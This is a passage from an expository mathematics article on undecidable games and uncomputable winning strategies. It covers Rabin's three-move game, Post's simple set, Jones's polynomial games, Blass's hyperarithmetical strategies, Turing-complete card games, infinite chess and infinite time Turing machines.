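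"A can win" means that there is an *x*1 such that for every *x*2 there is an *x*3, and so on up to *x*m, such that the referee declares A the winner. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions about whole numbers by their pattern of quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". A question is Sigma_*m* if it asks whether a statement with *m* alternating quantifiers is true, where the first is "there is" and a program can decide the part after the quantifiers. It is Pi_*m* if the first quantifier is "for every". Two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, since one number can encode a pair. Negating a Sigma_*m* statement gives a Pi_*m* statement, because "there is no number that works" means "every number fails".

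Whether A can win an *m*-move game is a Sigma_*m* question. Conversely, any Sigma_*m* question can be turned into an *m*-move game. A names the numbers that follow "there is", B names those that follow "for every", and A wins if the rest of the statement is true of the numbers named. A program that determined the winner of every *m*-move game would therefore answer every Sigma_*m* question.

Diagonalisation shows that an extra move can raise the difficulty at every level. Kleene found a way to list the Sigma_*m* sets so that a single *m*-move game tests whether any given number belongs to any given set on the list. The set of all numbers *k* that do not belong to the *k*th set is Pi_*m*, because its definition negates a Sigma_*m* statement. But for every *k*, it differs from the *k*th set on whether *k* is a member, so it isn't on the list. No *m*-move game with A starting can test membership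 in it, but a game with one more move can, if A's first number is ignored.

With no limit on the number of moves, no single level covers all the games. They can express any question in the language of arithmetic, which has addition, multiplication and quantifiers over the whole numbers. Logicians call the set of true statements in this language true arithmetic. The referee's rule can be simple, since J. P. Jones constructed undecidable games in which the winner depends only on the value of a polynomial at the numbers the players choose.

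Some games are as hard to analyze as arithmetic even though their rules involve no arithmetic. In 1970 Alistair Lachlan introduced games in which two players take turns forever, adding whole numbers to sets and never removing any. The winner depends on how the finished sets relate to one another, for example on whether one contains another. Logicians study these games because a winning strategy can show how to construct a computably enumerable set with a desired property. Lachlan conjectured that a program could determine the winner from the rules. Martin Kummer's *The complexity of recursion theoretic games* (2006) refuted this by showing that the problem is at least as hard as deciding which first-order statements of arithmetic are true.

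### Whether some program beats every program

A winning strategy in these games need not be computable. Michael Rabin described a three-move game that B can win, but not by following a program. Someone who wants a program to play for them would instead ask whether some program beats every program.

Suppose that every whole number is a legal move, that a program can recognise when the game is over and who has won, and that every play ends, though there may be no fixed limit on how long a play can last. An upper bound on the difficulty then follows from the definitions.

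1. A legitimate player must answer after every history. "For every history there is a number of steps within which *p* answers" is a Pi_2 statement.
2. If *p* and *q* are both legitimate, their match ends. "There is a number of steps within which *p* beats *q*" is Sigma_1.
3. The program *p* only has to beat legitimate opponents, so for each *q*, either *q* is not legitimate or *p* beats it. The first alternative denies a Pi_2 statement and is therefore Sigma_2, and so is the combination. Putting "for every *q*" in front makes it Pi_3.
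4. Requiring that *p* is legitimate leaves the statement at Pi_3. Putting "there is a *p*" in front makes it Sigma_4.

The question is therefore at most Sigma_4, but this bound can be lowered. Any win against *p* takes finitely many moves. A program can play those moves in order and name 0 in every other situation, so it always answers. Hence *p* beats every legitimate program exactly when no finite series of replies defeats it. The condition "for every finite series of replies and every number of steps, *p* has not lost by then" is Pi_1. Combining it with the Pi_2 condition that *p* is legitimate, and adding the quantifier "there is a *p*", gives Sigma_3.

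This bound does not rise with the length of the game. In a game of a hundred moves, whether A can win at all may be a Sigma_100 question, but whether a program can win for A is at most Sigma_3. A program is a finite text that determines all its replies in advance, so a single "there is" covers every choice it will make. The argument also implies that in games where every play ends, a program that beats every program beats every opponent, computable or not.

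### Card games that run programs

Most games that people play are decidable because they have finitely many positions. Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game, is an exception. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes how to arrange the game's cards so that they carry out the steps of a Turing machine.

The machine's tape is made of creatures. Each creature's type represents a symbol, and its strength represents its distance from the cell the machine is reading. Every few turns, a spell weakens all creatures by two points, which kills only the one in that cell. Its death triggers a card whose text a player has altered using other cards. The card creates a creature of a new type, which represents writing a new symbol. Further spells then adjust the strengths of the other creatures to represent the machine moving one cell along. The first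 player wins if and only if the machine stops.

Once the machine starts, neither player has any choices left, and the construction doesn't use chance or hidden cards. Determining who will win is still undecidable, so the difficulty doesn't come from the adversary.

In *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic*, Biderman (2020) added choices that the players, Alice and Bob, make before the machine starts. They name numbers for *n* turns. Alice picks hers by strengthening an attacking creature as many times as she likes, and the result becomes a row of blank cells on the tape. When Bob picks, another card lets him control Alice's turn. Delayed spells then clear away the extra cards and start the machine, which uses the numbers as its input. The choices act as alternating quantifiers, and since *n* can be any number, no level of the arithmetical hierarchy contains the question of who can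 win. All the cards fit in a 60-card deck legal in the Legacy tournament format.

Biderman conjectures that the question is exactly as hard as true arithmetic. It could be harder, because some cards make players choose between subsets of a set, and nobody has checked every card.

In *Deciding winning strategies in Yu-Gi-Oh! TCG is hard*, Nicolosi, Pisciotta and Bresolin (2026) studied another trading card game, whose cards don't seem able to run a Turing machine by themselves. They put the machine into a player's policy instead. The number of counters on one card records the machine's tape and state, and each turn the policy changes that number according to the machine's rules. They then asked whether a given computable policy wins against every possible play by the opponent.

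With a second deck, the player can make the opponent name a whole number whenever the policy needs one. Checking the policy is then Pi^1_1-complete, which is harder than every question in the arithmetical hierarchy. The raised 1 means that the statement being checked begins with a quantifier over infinite sequences of numbers. Here the statement is "for every infinite series of replies, there is a turn by which the policy has won".

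In games where every play ends, checking a given program was only a Pi_2 question, because any failure showed up after finitely many moves. A Yu-Gi-Oh! match without a time limit can go on forever, so a policy that never loses may also never win. Verifying that it wins requires ruling out every infinite series of replies that keeps the match going, including those that no program could produce. The exact classification assumes that a program can work out the result of any legal move. Nicolosi and colleagues believe this but leave it as a conjecture, since the game has more than 13,000 cards.

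### Chess on an endless board

Infinite chess uses the usual pieces on a board with no edges. A queen, rook or bishop can move any distance along an open line, so a player may have infinitely many legal moves. Without edges, two rooks can't checkmate a lone king, though they can on any large finite board.

In infinite chess, "White can force mate in *n* moves" means that there is a White move such that for every Black reply there is a White move, and so on, with up to 2*n* alternating quantifiers over infinitely many moves. *The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable* (Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht, 2012) proves that one program can determine whether White can force mate in *n* moves, for every *n* and every position with finitely many pieces, even though this looks as hard as a long game of naming numbers. The program can also play the fastest win.

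The rules of chess on an infinite board can be stated using addition without multiplication. Pawns have no last row to reach, so no new pieces appear, and a position can be described by a fixed number of coordinates, along with which pieces are still in play and whose turn it is. Two squares (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) lie on the same diagonal if *a* + *b* = *c* + *d* or *a* + *d* = *c* + *b*. Whether another piece stands between them can also be expressed using order and addition. "White can force mate in *n*" can therefore be written as a statement in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers with addition only.

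In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved this theory decidable by a method that removes the quantifiers one at a time. For example, "there is an *x* greater than *a* and less than *b*" is equivalent to "*b* is at least *a* + 2", which does not contain *x*. "There is an *x* such that *x* + *x* = *a*" means that *a* is even. The method replaces every quantifier with comparisons and divisibility tests like these, however many quantifiers there are and however they alternate. A program then only has to check facts about particular numbers. Similarly, in the simplest case on the board, a queen that gives mate from very far away along some line also gives mate from every square further out on that line, so a program needs to try only finitely many squares.

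Alternation by itself doesn't make a game undecidable. But arithmetic with both addition and multiplication can describe the run of any program, and each further alternation of quantifiers can then express questions one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

The method works for each particular *n*, but White may have a winning strategy with no fixed limit *n* on the number of moves. In some positions, White can force mate whatever Black plays, but Black can choose a move that delays mate for any number of moves. A program that tries *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on will confirm every win that has a fixed limit, but it will never confirm one of these. Brumleve and colleagues left open whether a program can decide, for every finite position, whether White has a winning strategy. They conjectured that no program can, and that the question lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

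Bolan and Tsevas (2026) settled the matter for positions with infinitely many pieces in *Universality of Infinite Chess*. They consider games in which two players name whole numbers, possibly forever, and any win is certain after finitely many moves. For every such game, they construct a chess position that White can win exactly when the first player can win that game. The two kings are trapped on one side of the board. Elsewhere, a white bishop and a black bishop chase each other through a network of diagonals, and a player names a number by choosing how far to travel along a diagonal. A player who reaches a junction with no exit loses.

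If a program can compute the original rules, a program can also compute where every piece stands, so the position is a valid input. Determining who can win from it is at least as hard as deciding all of true arithmetic. But the construction does not settle the question about finite positions.

It also gives a position where White has a computable strategy that defeats every program for Black, as well as many uncomputable strategies. White still cannot force a win, since Black can force a draw with a strategy that no program can follow. This is possible because a chess game can last forever, which counts as a draw. The earlier argument rules out such a case in games where every play ends.

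Bolan and Tsevas also discuss a version, considered by König in 1927, in which no piece may move more than seven squares. If there are finitely many pieces, Black then has finitely many replies at each turn. König's lemma implies that every forced win has a fixed limit on the number of moves it takes, so searching through *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on confirms every forced win.

### Teammates who can't see each other's moves

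The undecidable games described so far all have infinitely many positions. If a game has finitely many positions and the players see everything, Kalmár's rules find the winner even if the game has no maximum length. The rules can fail if some moves are hidden. Hearn (2006) proved in *Games, Puzzles, and Computation* that some team games with finite boards are undecidable.

In *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication*, Coulombe and Lynch (2022) study a particularly simple game. Two teammates play against one adversary on a finite automaton, a device that has finitely many states and changes state whenever it receives a bit. In each round, the adversary enters two bits. The first teammate sees only the first bit, the second teammate sees only the second, and each enters one bit in reply. The adversary sees everything. The team wins if the automaton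 reaches certain states, and the adversary wins if it reaches certain others. No program can determine, for every automaton, whether the team has policies that guarantee a win.

The idea is similar to questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Each teammate has to recite the run of a Turing machine, symbol by symbol, and the adversary controls how fast each one recites. If both teammates are at the same place, the automaton checks that their symbols match. If one is a machine step ahead, the automaton checks that the two recitations fit the machine's rules. A finite automaton can do both checks because each needs only a few symbols at a time. Neither teammate knows how far the other has got, so neither can tell which check is under way, and the only safe policy is to recite the true run. If they win by reaching the end of the run, they can guarantee a win only if the machine stops.

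This problem doesn't arise for a single player with hidden information who must reach a winning state for certain, because that player can keep track of the set of positions that fit what they have seen. A game with finitely many positions has finitely many such sets, so one can apply Kalmár's rules to the sets instead of to single positions. With two teammates, each must also consider what the other has seen, what the other thinks they have seen, and so on, and no finite list covers all the possibilities.

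Hearn considered it philosophically important that a game can be undecidable even with finite physical resources. But only the board is finite, since a winning team may have to remember a very long history, and no program can compute from the rules how long that history is.

These games are no harder than the halting problem, though. *Toward a General Theory of Motion Planning Complexity* (2018) uses König's lemma to show that if the team can force a win, it can do so within a fixed number of rounds, because the adversary has finitely many choices in each round. A program can try all policies for one round, then for two, and so on, and will eventually find one that guarantees a win if any exists. Whether the team can force a win is therefore a Sigma_1 question, as it is in Poonen's one-move game.

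Coulombe and Lynch also let the teammates send each other messages. If both can pass on everything about their moves, the game becomes decidable. If each can send less than one bit per round on average, it stays undecidable. To prove the second result, they modify the automaton so that the messages are useless. Suppose the teammates may exchange one bit each in every tenth round. In that round, the new automaton makes the team lose unless each teammate enters the bit that the adversary gave to the other. The teammates have to use their messages to share those bits, so they learn nothing that helps them in the other nine rounds, when they play the original game.

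### Planning without an adversary

Chance can replace both the teammate and the adversary. *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?* (Carayol and Serre, 2020) discusses a single player who moves through finitely many states, where some moves are random and the player can't always tell which state they are in. The goal is to visit the bad states only finitely often, with probability 1. No program can decide in every case whether a policy achieves this, although the question is decidable if the player always knows the current state.

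The exact probabilities matter here, so it is not enough to track which states are possible. Suppose that a policy visits a bad state with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in successive stages. The expected number of bad visits is 1, so with probability 1 they eventually stop. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, independently, their sum is infinite and the bad visits go on forever with probability 1. The same states are possible at every stage in both cases. A player who reasons about probabilities has infinitely many situations to distinguish, even with only a few states.

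Carayol and Serre therefore suggest other ways to judge a policy. One is to accept it if it loses at most countably many plays, meaning that the losing plays fit in a numbered list. Another is to accept it if its losing plays form a topologically small set. Both lead to decidable questions in cases where the question about probability is undecidable. But a topologically small set can have probability 1, so a policy that passes the second test may lose almost every time.

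## Games with a winning strategy that no program can play

The quiz about halting programs has a winning strategy that no program can play, but no program can referee the quiz either. Michael Rabin's *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957) describes a three-move game that avoids this flaw because the referee has to do only one short computation.

### Rabin's three-move game

Player A names a whole number *x*1. Player B sees it and names *x*2. A then names *x*3, and wins if *x*1 + *x*2 = *g*(*x*3). Otherwise B wins. Both players know the function *g*, and a program can compute it. Its values *g*(0), *g*(1), *g*(2) and so on are the members of some set S.

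The first two moves fix a sum, and A then has one chance to say where on the list that sum appears. A can do this only if the sum belongs to S, so B should make the sum fall outside S. If S contained just the even numbers, a program could play for B by always making the sum odd.

Rabin used a simple set instead. A set S of numbers is simple if it is computably enumerable (a program can list its members) and infinitely many numbers lie outside it, but every program that lists infinitely many different numbers lists at least one member of S.

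B can always win. Infinitely many numbers are outside S, so for any *x*1 there is a number *t* outside S that is at least as large as *x*1. B names *t* − *x*1, which makes the sum *t*, and no *x*3 gives *g*(*x*3) = *t*.

Suppose that a program could always win for B, replying to each opening *x*1 with *w*(*x*1). Another program could then print 0 + *w*(0), 1 + *w*(1), 2 + *w*(2) and so on. All these sums would be outside S, since otherwise A could beat the first program. Infinitely many of them would be different, because the sum for opening *x*1 is at least *x*1. The second program would then list infinitely many numbers outside S, which is impossible if S is simple. So every program for B loses to some opening.

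Suppes (1958), reviewing Rabin's paper for *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, called the result intuitively surprising because classical theorems easily show that such a short game has a winning strategy.

### Post's simple set

Emil Post showed in 1944 that simple sets exist. His construction numbers all the programs that list whole numbers and runs them side by side. The first time program *i* lists a number greater than 2*i*, the construction adds that number to S and ignores program *i* from then on.

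1. The construction is itself a program that lists S, so S is computably enumerable.
2. If program *i* lists infinitely many numbers, one of them must be greater than 2*i*, and the first such number goes into S. So no program lists infinitely many numbers that are all outside S.
3. Program *i* adds at most one number, which is greater than 2*i*. Only programs 1 to *n* − 1 can therefore add a number between 1 and 2*n*, so at most *n* − 1 of those 2*n* numbers are in S. At least *n* + 1 are outside it, and since *n* can be as large as we like, the complement is infinite.

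The construction is another diagonalisation. For every infinite set that a program can list, it finds a number at which that set differs from the complement of S.

The third step also shows that B never needs a reply larger than A's opening number, *x*1. If A opens with 100, for example, the replies 0 to 100 give the sums 100 to 200. At most 99 of those sums are in S, so at least two of the 101 replies win. The same argument works for every opening above 0. The rules could therefore limit B to replies no larger than *x*1, and B could still always win, but not with a program. B's difficulty is in checking the replies, because A has infinitely many possible answers to each one. A program that lists S will eventually identify any losing reply but will never confirm a winning one.

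### One opening at a time

For any one opening, some program wins for B, because a winning reply is a number and some program prints that number. Likewise, for any single case of the halting problem, some program gives the right answer. A longer program could contain a table of winning replies to the first million openings. But a table for every opening would be infinite, and Rabin's proof shows that no finite set of instructions can generate it.

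Proofs don't help B much either. A program could list all the numbers that the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms prove to be outside S. If the axioms are consistent, those numbers are outside S, so there can be only finitely many. So for all large enough openings *x*1, the axioms cannot prove that any particular reply wins, although they prove that at least two of the replies from 0 to *x*1 win.

If both players must be programs, neither side has a program that beats every program on the other side, even though B has a winning strategy. Every program for B loses to some pair of numbers *x*1 and *x*3, and a program for A can be written to play that pair. Any given program for A always opens with the same number, so some program for B beats it by playing a winning reply to that number.

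According to Suppes, Rabin also studied repeated games in which B uses the same computable strategy every time. After finitely many games, A can discover how to win. For example, A can open with 0, 1, 2 and so on, record the sums, and list a few more members of S after each game. Since B's strategy is computable, one of the recorded sums must eventually appear on the list. A can then win every later game by repeating the opening that led to that sum and naming its place on the list.

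Suppose we change Post's construction so that program *i* can add only a number greater than 10^*i*. The set is still simple, but B can now win almost every time by choosing at random. At most eight of the numbers up to a billion belong to the set. If A opens with a number below 500 million, B can choose at random among all replies that keep the sum at or below a billion. There are more than 500 million such replies, and at most eight lose. By choosing from a larger range, B can make the chance of losing as small as it likes, whatever the opening. A program with a source of random numbers is therefore epsilon-optimal in this version of the game, although no program without one can guarantee a win.

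### Polynomial games

The referee in Rabin's game has to run a program for *g*. J. P. Jones found other games with a winning strategy that no program can play, in which the referee only needs to add, subtract and multiply.

These games rely on a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. For every computably enumerable set, there is a polynomial *p*(*t*, *y*1, …, *y*k) with integer coefficients such that *t* belongs to the set exactly when the equation *p* = 0 has a solution for *y*1 to *y*k. Applying the theorem to a simple set turns Rabin's game into a polynomial one. The players fix *t* = *x*1 + *x*2 as before, A then names *y*1 to *y*k, and A wins if the polynomial equals zero. (If the players must take turns throughout, B's later numbers can be left out of the polynomial.) B can always win by choosing *x*2 so that *t* is outside the set, but no program can find such an *x*2 for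 every *x*1.

In 1982 Jones published an explicit polynomial, reprinted in Sadovnikov's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, that defines a game between two players, Alexander and Xerxes. They take turns naming numbers, thirteen each, with Alexander starting, and Xerxes wins if the polynomial equals zero. Xerxes has a winning strategy but no computable one. In *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games*, Jones (1991) notes that there are games of only six moves in which neither player has a computable winning strategy.

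Jones proved that some games of four moves have no winning strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A slower program might still play such a strategy, and that would be good enough for the owner of Yitz's laptop. In games of two moves, deciding whether the first player can win is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

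In other polynomial games the winner does have a computable strategy, and the hard part is something else. Sadovnikov gives this example:

(*x*1 + *a*2)² + 1 = (*x*2 + 2)(*x*3 + 2)

Xerxes names *x*1, Alexander names *a*2, and Xerxes then names *x*2 and *x*3, trying to make the two sides of the equation equal. The right-hand side can be any composite number but never a prime, so Alexander wins if the left-hand side is prime. If there are infinitely many primes of the form *k*² + 1, Alexander can always find an *a*2 that makes the left-hand side prime. If there are only finitely many, Xerxes can win by choosing an *x*1 larger than every such *k*.

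Whichever player has a winning strategy, a program can play it. Alexander's program would try *a*2 = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found a prime. Xerxes's program would open with one fixed number and later factorise the left-hand side. But which of them can win depends on whether there are infinitely many such primes, and that was an open question when Sadovnikov wrote.

In another of Sadovnikov's examples, only Alexander's first number matters. Alexander wins if that number is outside a certain computably enumerable set, and Xerxes tries to show that it is inside by solving an equation. No program can tell for every number whether it is a winning opening. But Alexander needs only one winning opening, so a program that always plays the same winning number is a winning strategy. B's task in Rabin's game is harder because B needs a winning reply to each of infinitely many openings.

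### Halting oracles beyond every finite level

A program with a level-1 halting oracle could play a winning strategy for B in Rabin's game, because it could check whether a given number ever appears in the list of S. Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, worked out how strong an oracle other games can require.

In Blass's games, the players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set G. G is computable when a program can always determine the winner after finitely many moves. The players could stop at that point, so games with a computable G are essentially Rabin's games without a fixed limit on the number of moves.

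To measure how hard the strategies are to compute, we need to extend the series of halting oracles beyond levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can combine all these levels into one oracle, which takes a question and a level number and returns that level's answer. This oracle can answer every question in the arithmetical hierarchy. But programs that consult it have their own halting problem, so there is a stronger oracle above it, and another above that.

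Ordinals number these levels. They continue the whole numbers, so after 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, …, and after all of those ω + ω. Each ordinal describes the shape of a well-order, an ordering in which no sequence can go down forever. An ordinal is computable if a program can compare any two items in some well-order of that shape. For example, ω + ω is computable because it is the shape of the even numbers in their usual order followed by the odd numbers in theirs, and a program can tell which of two numbers comes first in this ordering.

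A set or strategy is hyperarithmetical if a program can compute it using the oracle at some computable ordinal level. Blass proved that in every game with computable rules, one of the players has a hyperarithmetical winning strategy.

The proof resembles backward induction. Each position's label is the player who can win from there. If the result is already settled, the label is the winner. Otherwise, the label is the player to move if some move leads to a position labeled with that player, and the opponent if no move does.

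Only one labelling obeys these rules. Suppose two labellings differed at some position. One would assign it to the player to move, so it would also assign that player at least one of the positions one move later. The other would assign all of those positions to the opponent. The labellings would therefore also differ at a position one move later, then at another a move after that, and so on forever. This is impossible because every play is settled after finitely many moves, and the labellings must match from then on.

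The rules can be written as statements of arithmetic. By a standard theorem, a labelling is hyperarithmetical if it is the only one that satisfies such statements. The player whose label is on the starting position can then win by always naming the smallest number that leads to another position with that label.

Finite levels are not always enough, because each extra move can raise the level needed. If the first player names *n* and *n* more moves follow, labelling the positions for every *n* can require the combined oracle at level ω. Longer games can require oracles at higher ordinal levels in the same way.

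### A game that asks "is *n* in A?"

Blass also proved that no level of this series is high enough for every game. For any hyperarithmetical set A, there is a game with computable rules in which every winning strategy can be used to decide A.

The simplest case is the halting quiz with a small change to its rules. The first player names a program, and the second says whether it stops. If the second player answers "it stops", they must also name a number of steps, and they win if the program stops within that many. If they answer "it runs forever", the first player names a number of steps and wins if the program stops within that many. A program can referee this quiz. The second player can always win by answering correctly, but the first player can win after any wrong answer, so a winning strategy for the second player must solve the halting problem.

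For harder sets, one number may not be enough to prove an answer wrong. Blass makes the players back up their claims with sequences that go down forever. For each *n*, a program can describe two orderings, P and Q, exactly one of which is a well-order. P is the well-order if *n* belongs to A, and Q is if it does not. The game then goes as follows:

1. The first player names *n*, which amounts to asking "is *n* in A?"
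2. The second player answers "yes" or "no".
3. After "yes", the second player must keep naming members of Q, each lower than the one before, while the first player must do the same in P. After "no", they swap orderings.
4. Whoever first fails to do this loses.

Suppose that *n* belongs to A and the second player says "yes". Q is not a well-order, so the second player can keep descending in it forever. The first player has to descend in P, which is a well-order, and must eventually fail. If the second player says "no" instead, the orderings are swapped and the second player must eventually fail, as long as the first player makes no mistakes. The same reasoning applies when *n* is outside A.

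The referee only has to check whether each new number belongs to the right ordering and is lower than that player's previous one. Every play ends, because nobody can keep descending forever in a well-order. Kummer showed that deciding who can win is very hard for Lachlan's games, but in these games the second player always can. Every winning strategy must answer the first question correctly for every *n*, so a program with access to such a strategy could decide A by opening with *n* and reading the reply.

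If A is the set of true statements of arithmetic, coded as numbers, no oracle at a finite level is enough to play the winning strategy. Unlike in Rabin's game, choosing at random doesn't help much. If A is undecidable, no program with a random source can answer correctly with a probability above 1/2 for every *n*. If one could, an ordinary program could decide A by simulating more and more of the random program's possible choices until answers with a total probability above 1/2 agreed.

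### When one player wins only by lasting forever

In the games so far, a program can confirm a win by either player after finitely many moves. Blass's last theorem requires this only for the first player's wins. The winning set G is then computably enumerable, and the second player may be able to win only by avoiding defeat forever.

Blass uses an ordering that a program can compute and that has infinite descending sequences, none of them hyperarithmetical. The second player must write out one of these sequences and loses at the first mistake. The first player's moves have no effect. The second player has a winning strategy because such a sequence exists. But playing any winning strategy against an opponent who always names 0 would produce such a sequence, so no winning strategy can be hyperarithmetical.

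*On Winning Strategies for Fσ Games* (Aguilera and Lubarsky, 2023) gives the exact bound for games of this kind. One of the players always has a winning strategy that a program can compute with an oracle for Kleene's O, a set that encodes all the computable ordinals and can be used to decide whether any computable ordering is a well-order. If the first player can win, a hyperarithmetical strategy is enough, but the other player, who has to last forever, may need one that is not hyperarithmetical.

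Aguilera and Lubarsky also distinguish having a winning strategy from knowing that it wins. Suppose the first player wins as soon as the game ends, and every play does end. Any strategy then wins, including one that always names 0, which a very short program can play. But to know that it wins, one must know that no play goes on forever. Aguilera and Lubarsky show this by assigning an ordinal to every position so that the ordinals get smaller with each move. Since ordinals can't keep getting smaller forever, every play must end.

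## What infinitely fast machines can and cannot win

No program can guarantee B a win in Rabin's game, because B's reply is safe only if a certain number never appears on an endless list, and no program can read such a list to the end. A Zeno machine can read the whole list because it fits infinitely many steps into one second.

### A flag and a lamp

To find out whether a program *p* ever stops, a Zeno machine simulates *p* one step at a time and uses the first cell of its tape as a flag. The cell starts at 0, and the machine changes it to 1 if *p* stops. After one second, the user looks at the cell and sees a 1 if *p* stopped or a 0 if it never will.

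In Rabin's game, B can use one flag for each reply. If A opens with 100, the machine lists the members of S and raises the matching flag whenever one of the sums from 100 to 200 appears. After a second, at least two of the 101 flags are still down, and B wins by choosing any reply whose flag is down.

This assumes that a cell which has stopped changing still has the same value when the second is up. The rules of a Turing machine don't guarantee that, because they determine each configuration from the one before, and no step comes immediately before the end of the second.

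In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson described a lamp that is on for half a minute, off for a quarter, on for an eighth, and so on, and asked whether it is on or off after one minute. Hamkins remarks in *Infinite Time Turing Machines* that the literature is full of answers. Thomson argued that the lamp can't be either, because every time it was on it later went off, and vice versa. He concluded that nobody can complete infinitely many tasks. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description covers only the moments before the minute is up, so either state is consistent with it. The definition of an infinitely fast machine must therefore include a rule for what state it is in after infinitely many steps.

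Even under the obvious rule that whatever has stopped changing stays as it is, a player who improves their position with every move can still lose everything after infinitely many moves. Hamkins imagines someone who owns infinitely many dollar bills, numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on. The Devil buys the lowest-numbered bill for two bills with higher numbers, and repeats this infinitely often within an hour. The seller gains a dollar at every exchange but ends up with nothing, because bill *n* goes to the Devil at the *n*th exchange and never comes back.

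Physicists have described spacetimes, allowed by general relativity, in which a traveller could receive the result of an infinite search after a finite time. Nobody has shown that our universe allows this, and most of the literature treats infinitely fast machines as purely mathematical objects.

### The ladder of oracles

A Zeno machine can simulate all programs side by side, using a flag to record whether each one has stopped. After one second, its tape contains a table of which programs stop, which is the same information a level-1 halting oracle provides. If the machine can then run for another second, it can use this table to simulate programs that consult a level-1 oracle, and print a second table of which of those stop. That gives it a level-2 oracle, and each further second adds a level.

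The ladder of oracles has no top level, because the proof about the halting problem works at every level. The proof only requires that the program *q* can run the predictor H and then do the opposite of what H predicts. Suppose H uses a level-1 oracle to predict whether any given program with a level-1 oracle stops. Since *q* runs H, *q* is also a program with a level-1 oracle, and H gives the wrong answer about it. A machine with a level-*m* oracle can settle the halting problem for every level below its own, but not for its own.

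Arbital explains that theorists use the ladder to set up simple relations between imaginary agents. An agent with a stronger oracle can predict a weaker one by simulating it, while the weaker agent, if it has a strong enough proof system, can still prove things about the stronger one. (Reflective oracles, which avoid the ladder by answering some questions at random, allow agents to be equals.)

Level *m* corresponds to games in which players take turns naming *m* whole numbers in total. Whether A can win such a game is a Sigma_*m* question, so a level-*m* oracle can answer it. If A can win, a level-(*m* − 1) oracle is enough to play a winning strategy. A tries 0, 1, 2 and so on as an opening, each time asking the oracle whether B could win the remaining game of *m* − 1 moves, until the answer is no. The search ends because a winning opening exists. Later moves are easier because less of the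 game remains. In Rabin's game, only one move is left after B's reply, so B needs only a level-1 oracle.

No finite level is enough for all of Blass's games, since in one of them the second player must correctly answer any question about arithmetic that the first player asks. To build an oracle that answers all such questions, a Zeno machine would need either infinitely many seconds or one second in which each level takes half as long as the last. It would then have to keep computing after a limit of limits.

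### Infinite time Turing machines

Jeffrey Kidder defined a machine that can do this in 1989, and worked out its early theory with Joel Hamkins when both were graduate students at Berkeley. Their notes sat in Hamkins's filing cabinet until 1996. Hamkins and Lewis later developed them into a full theory in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*.

The machine has an ordinary tape, an ordinary head and a finite program, but ordinals number its steps. Steps such as ω and ω + ω, which have no step immediately before them, are limits. At every limit, three things happen:

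- The head returns to the first cell.
- The machine enters a special "limit" state, for which the program can have its own instructions.
- A cell that has stopped changing keeps its value, and a cell that has changed infinitely often gets a 1.

If 1 stands for "on", Thomson's lamp is on after a minute. Hamkins notes that using a rule that sets cells that alternate endlessly to 0 instead doesn't change what the machines can compute.

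This rule lets the machine use lamps as well as flags. In the two-move game described earlier, A can win exactly when a program *p* stops on only finitely many inputs. The machine runs *p* on all inputs side by side, and switches a cell from 0 to 1 and back whenever *p* stops on another input. If this happens infinitely often, the cell contains 1 at the limit and B can win. Otherwise it contains 0 and A can win. The machine therefore needs only one limit to decide a question that otherwise requires a level-2 oracle.

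Hamkins and Lewis proved that the questions a machine can settle with a fixed finite number of limits are exactly those in the arithmetical hierarchy. If the time bound can be any computable ordinal, the machine can decide exactly the hyperarithmetical sets. This is enough to play all of Blass's games in which a program can always determine the winner after finitely many moves.

With no time limit, the machine can also tell whether an ordering of whole numbers is a well-order, meaning that no sequence in it goes down forever. The input tape contains a 1 or a 0 for each pair of numbers to show which comes first.

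1. The machine searches for the lowest member. It writes down the first number it finds and replaces it whenever it finds a lower one, switching a lamp on and off each time.
2. If the lamp is on at the next limit, the machine has kept finding lower numbers forever, so the ordering is not a well-order.
3. If the lamp is off, the number written down is the lowest member. The machine erases it from the ordering and starts again with the rest.
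4. An erased entry never returns, so even at a limit of limits the tape correctly shows which members are left. If the machine ever finds that none are left, the ordering was a well-order.

An ordinary program can turn any Pi^1_1 question into one asking whether some ordering is a well-order, so infinite time machines can answer all Pi^1_1 questions. One such question is whether a given policy in Yu-Gi-Oh! wins against every series of replies. Another is whether the first player can win a game in which a program can confirm that player's wins after finitely many moves.

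In such games, one player always has a winning strategy that a program can compute from Kleene's O, a result that Aguilera and Lubarsky trace back to Moschovakis. Membership in Kleene's O is a Pi^1_1 question, so an infinite time machine can decide it and play that strategy. This works even when the winning side is a second player who wins only by lasting forever and has no hyperarithmetical winning strategy.

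### What these machines cannot do

Hamkins and Lewis showed that every infinite time computation either stops or enters a permanent loop after countably many steps. Any countable series of steps can fit into one second if the machine speeds up suitably, so running it longer would not help.

These machines can't solve their own halting problem, because *q* can run H through however many limits H needs and then do the opposite. They also can't work out how long to wait before concluding that a program will never stop. There are only countably many programs, so every program that ever stops when started on a blank tape has done so by some countable ordinal. But no infinite time machine can write down an ordering that long. If it could, it could use the ordering as a clock and solve the halting problem.

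Hamkins and Lewis also found an infinite sequence of bits that an infinite time machine can recognise but no such machine can write, a result they call the Lost Melody Theorem. It gives a game much like Rabin's. A player names one bit per turn forever, and wins if the bits form that sequence. An infinite time machine can check whether the player has won, and a winning strategy exists, but no infinite time machine can compute that strategy. If one could, it could run the strategy for every turn and write out the whole sequence.

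### Games that nobody wins at a finite stage

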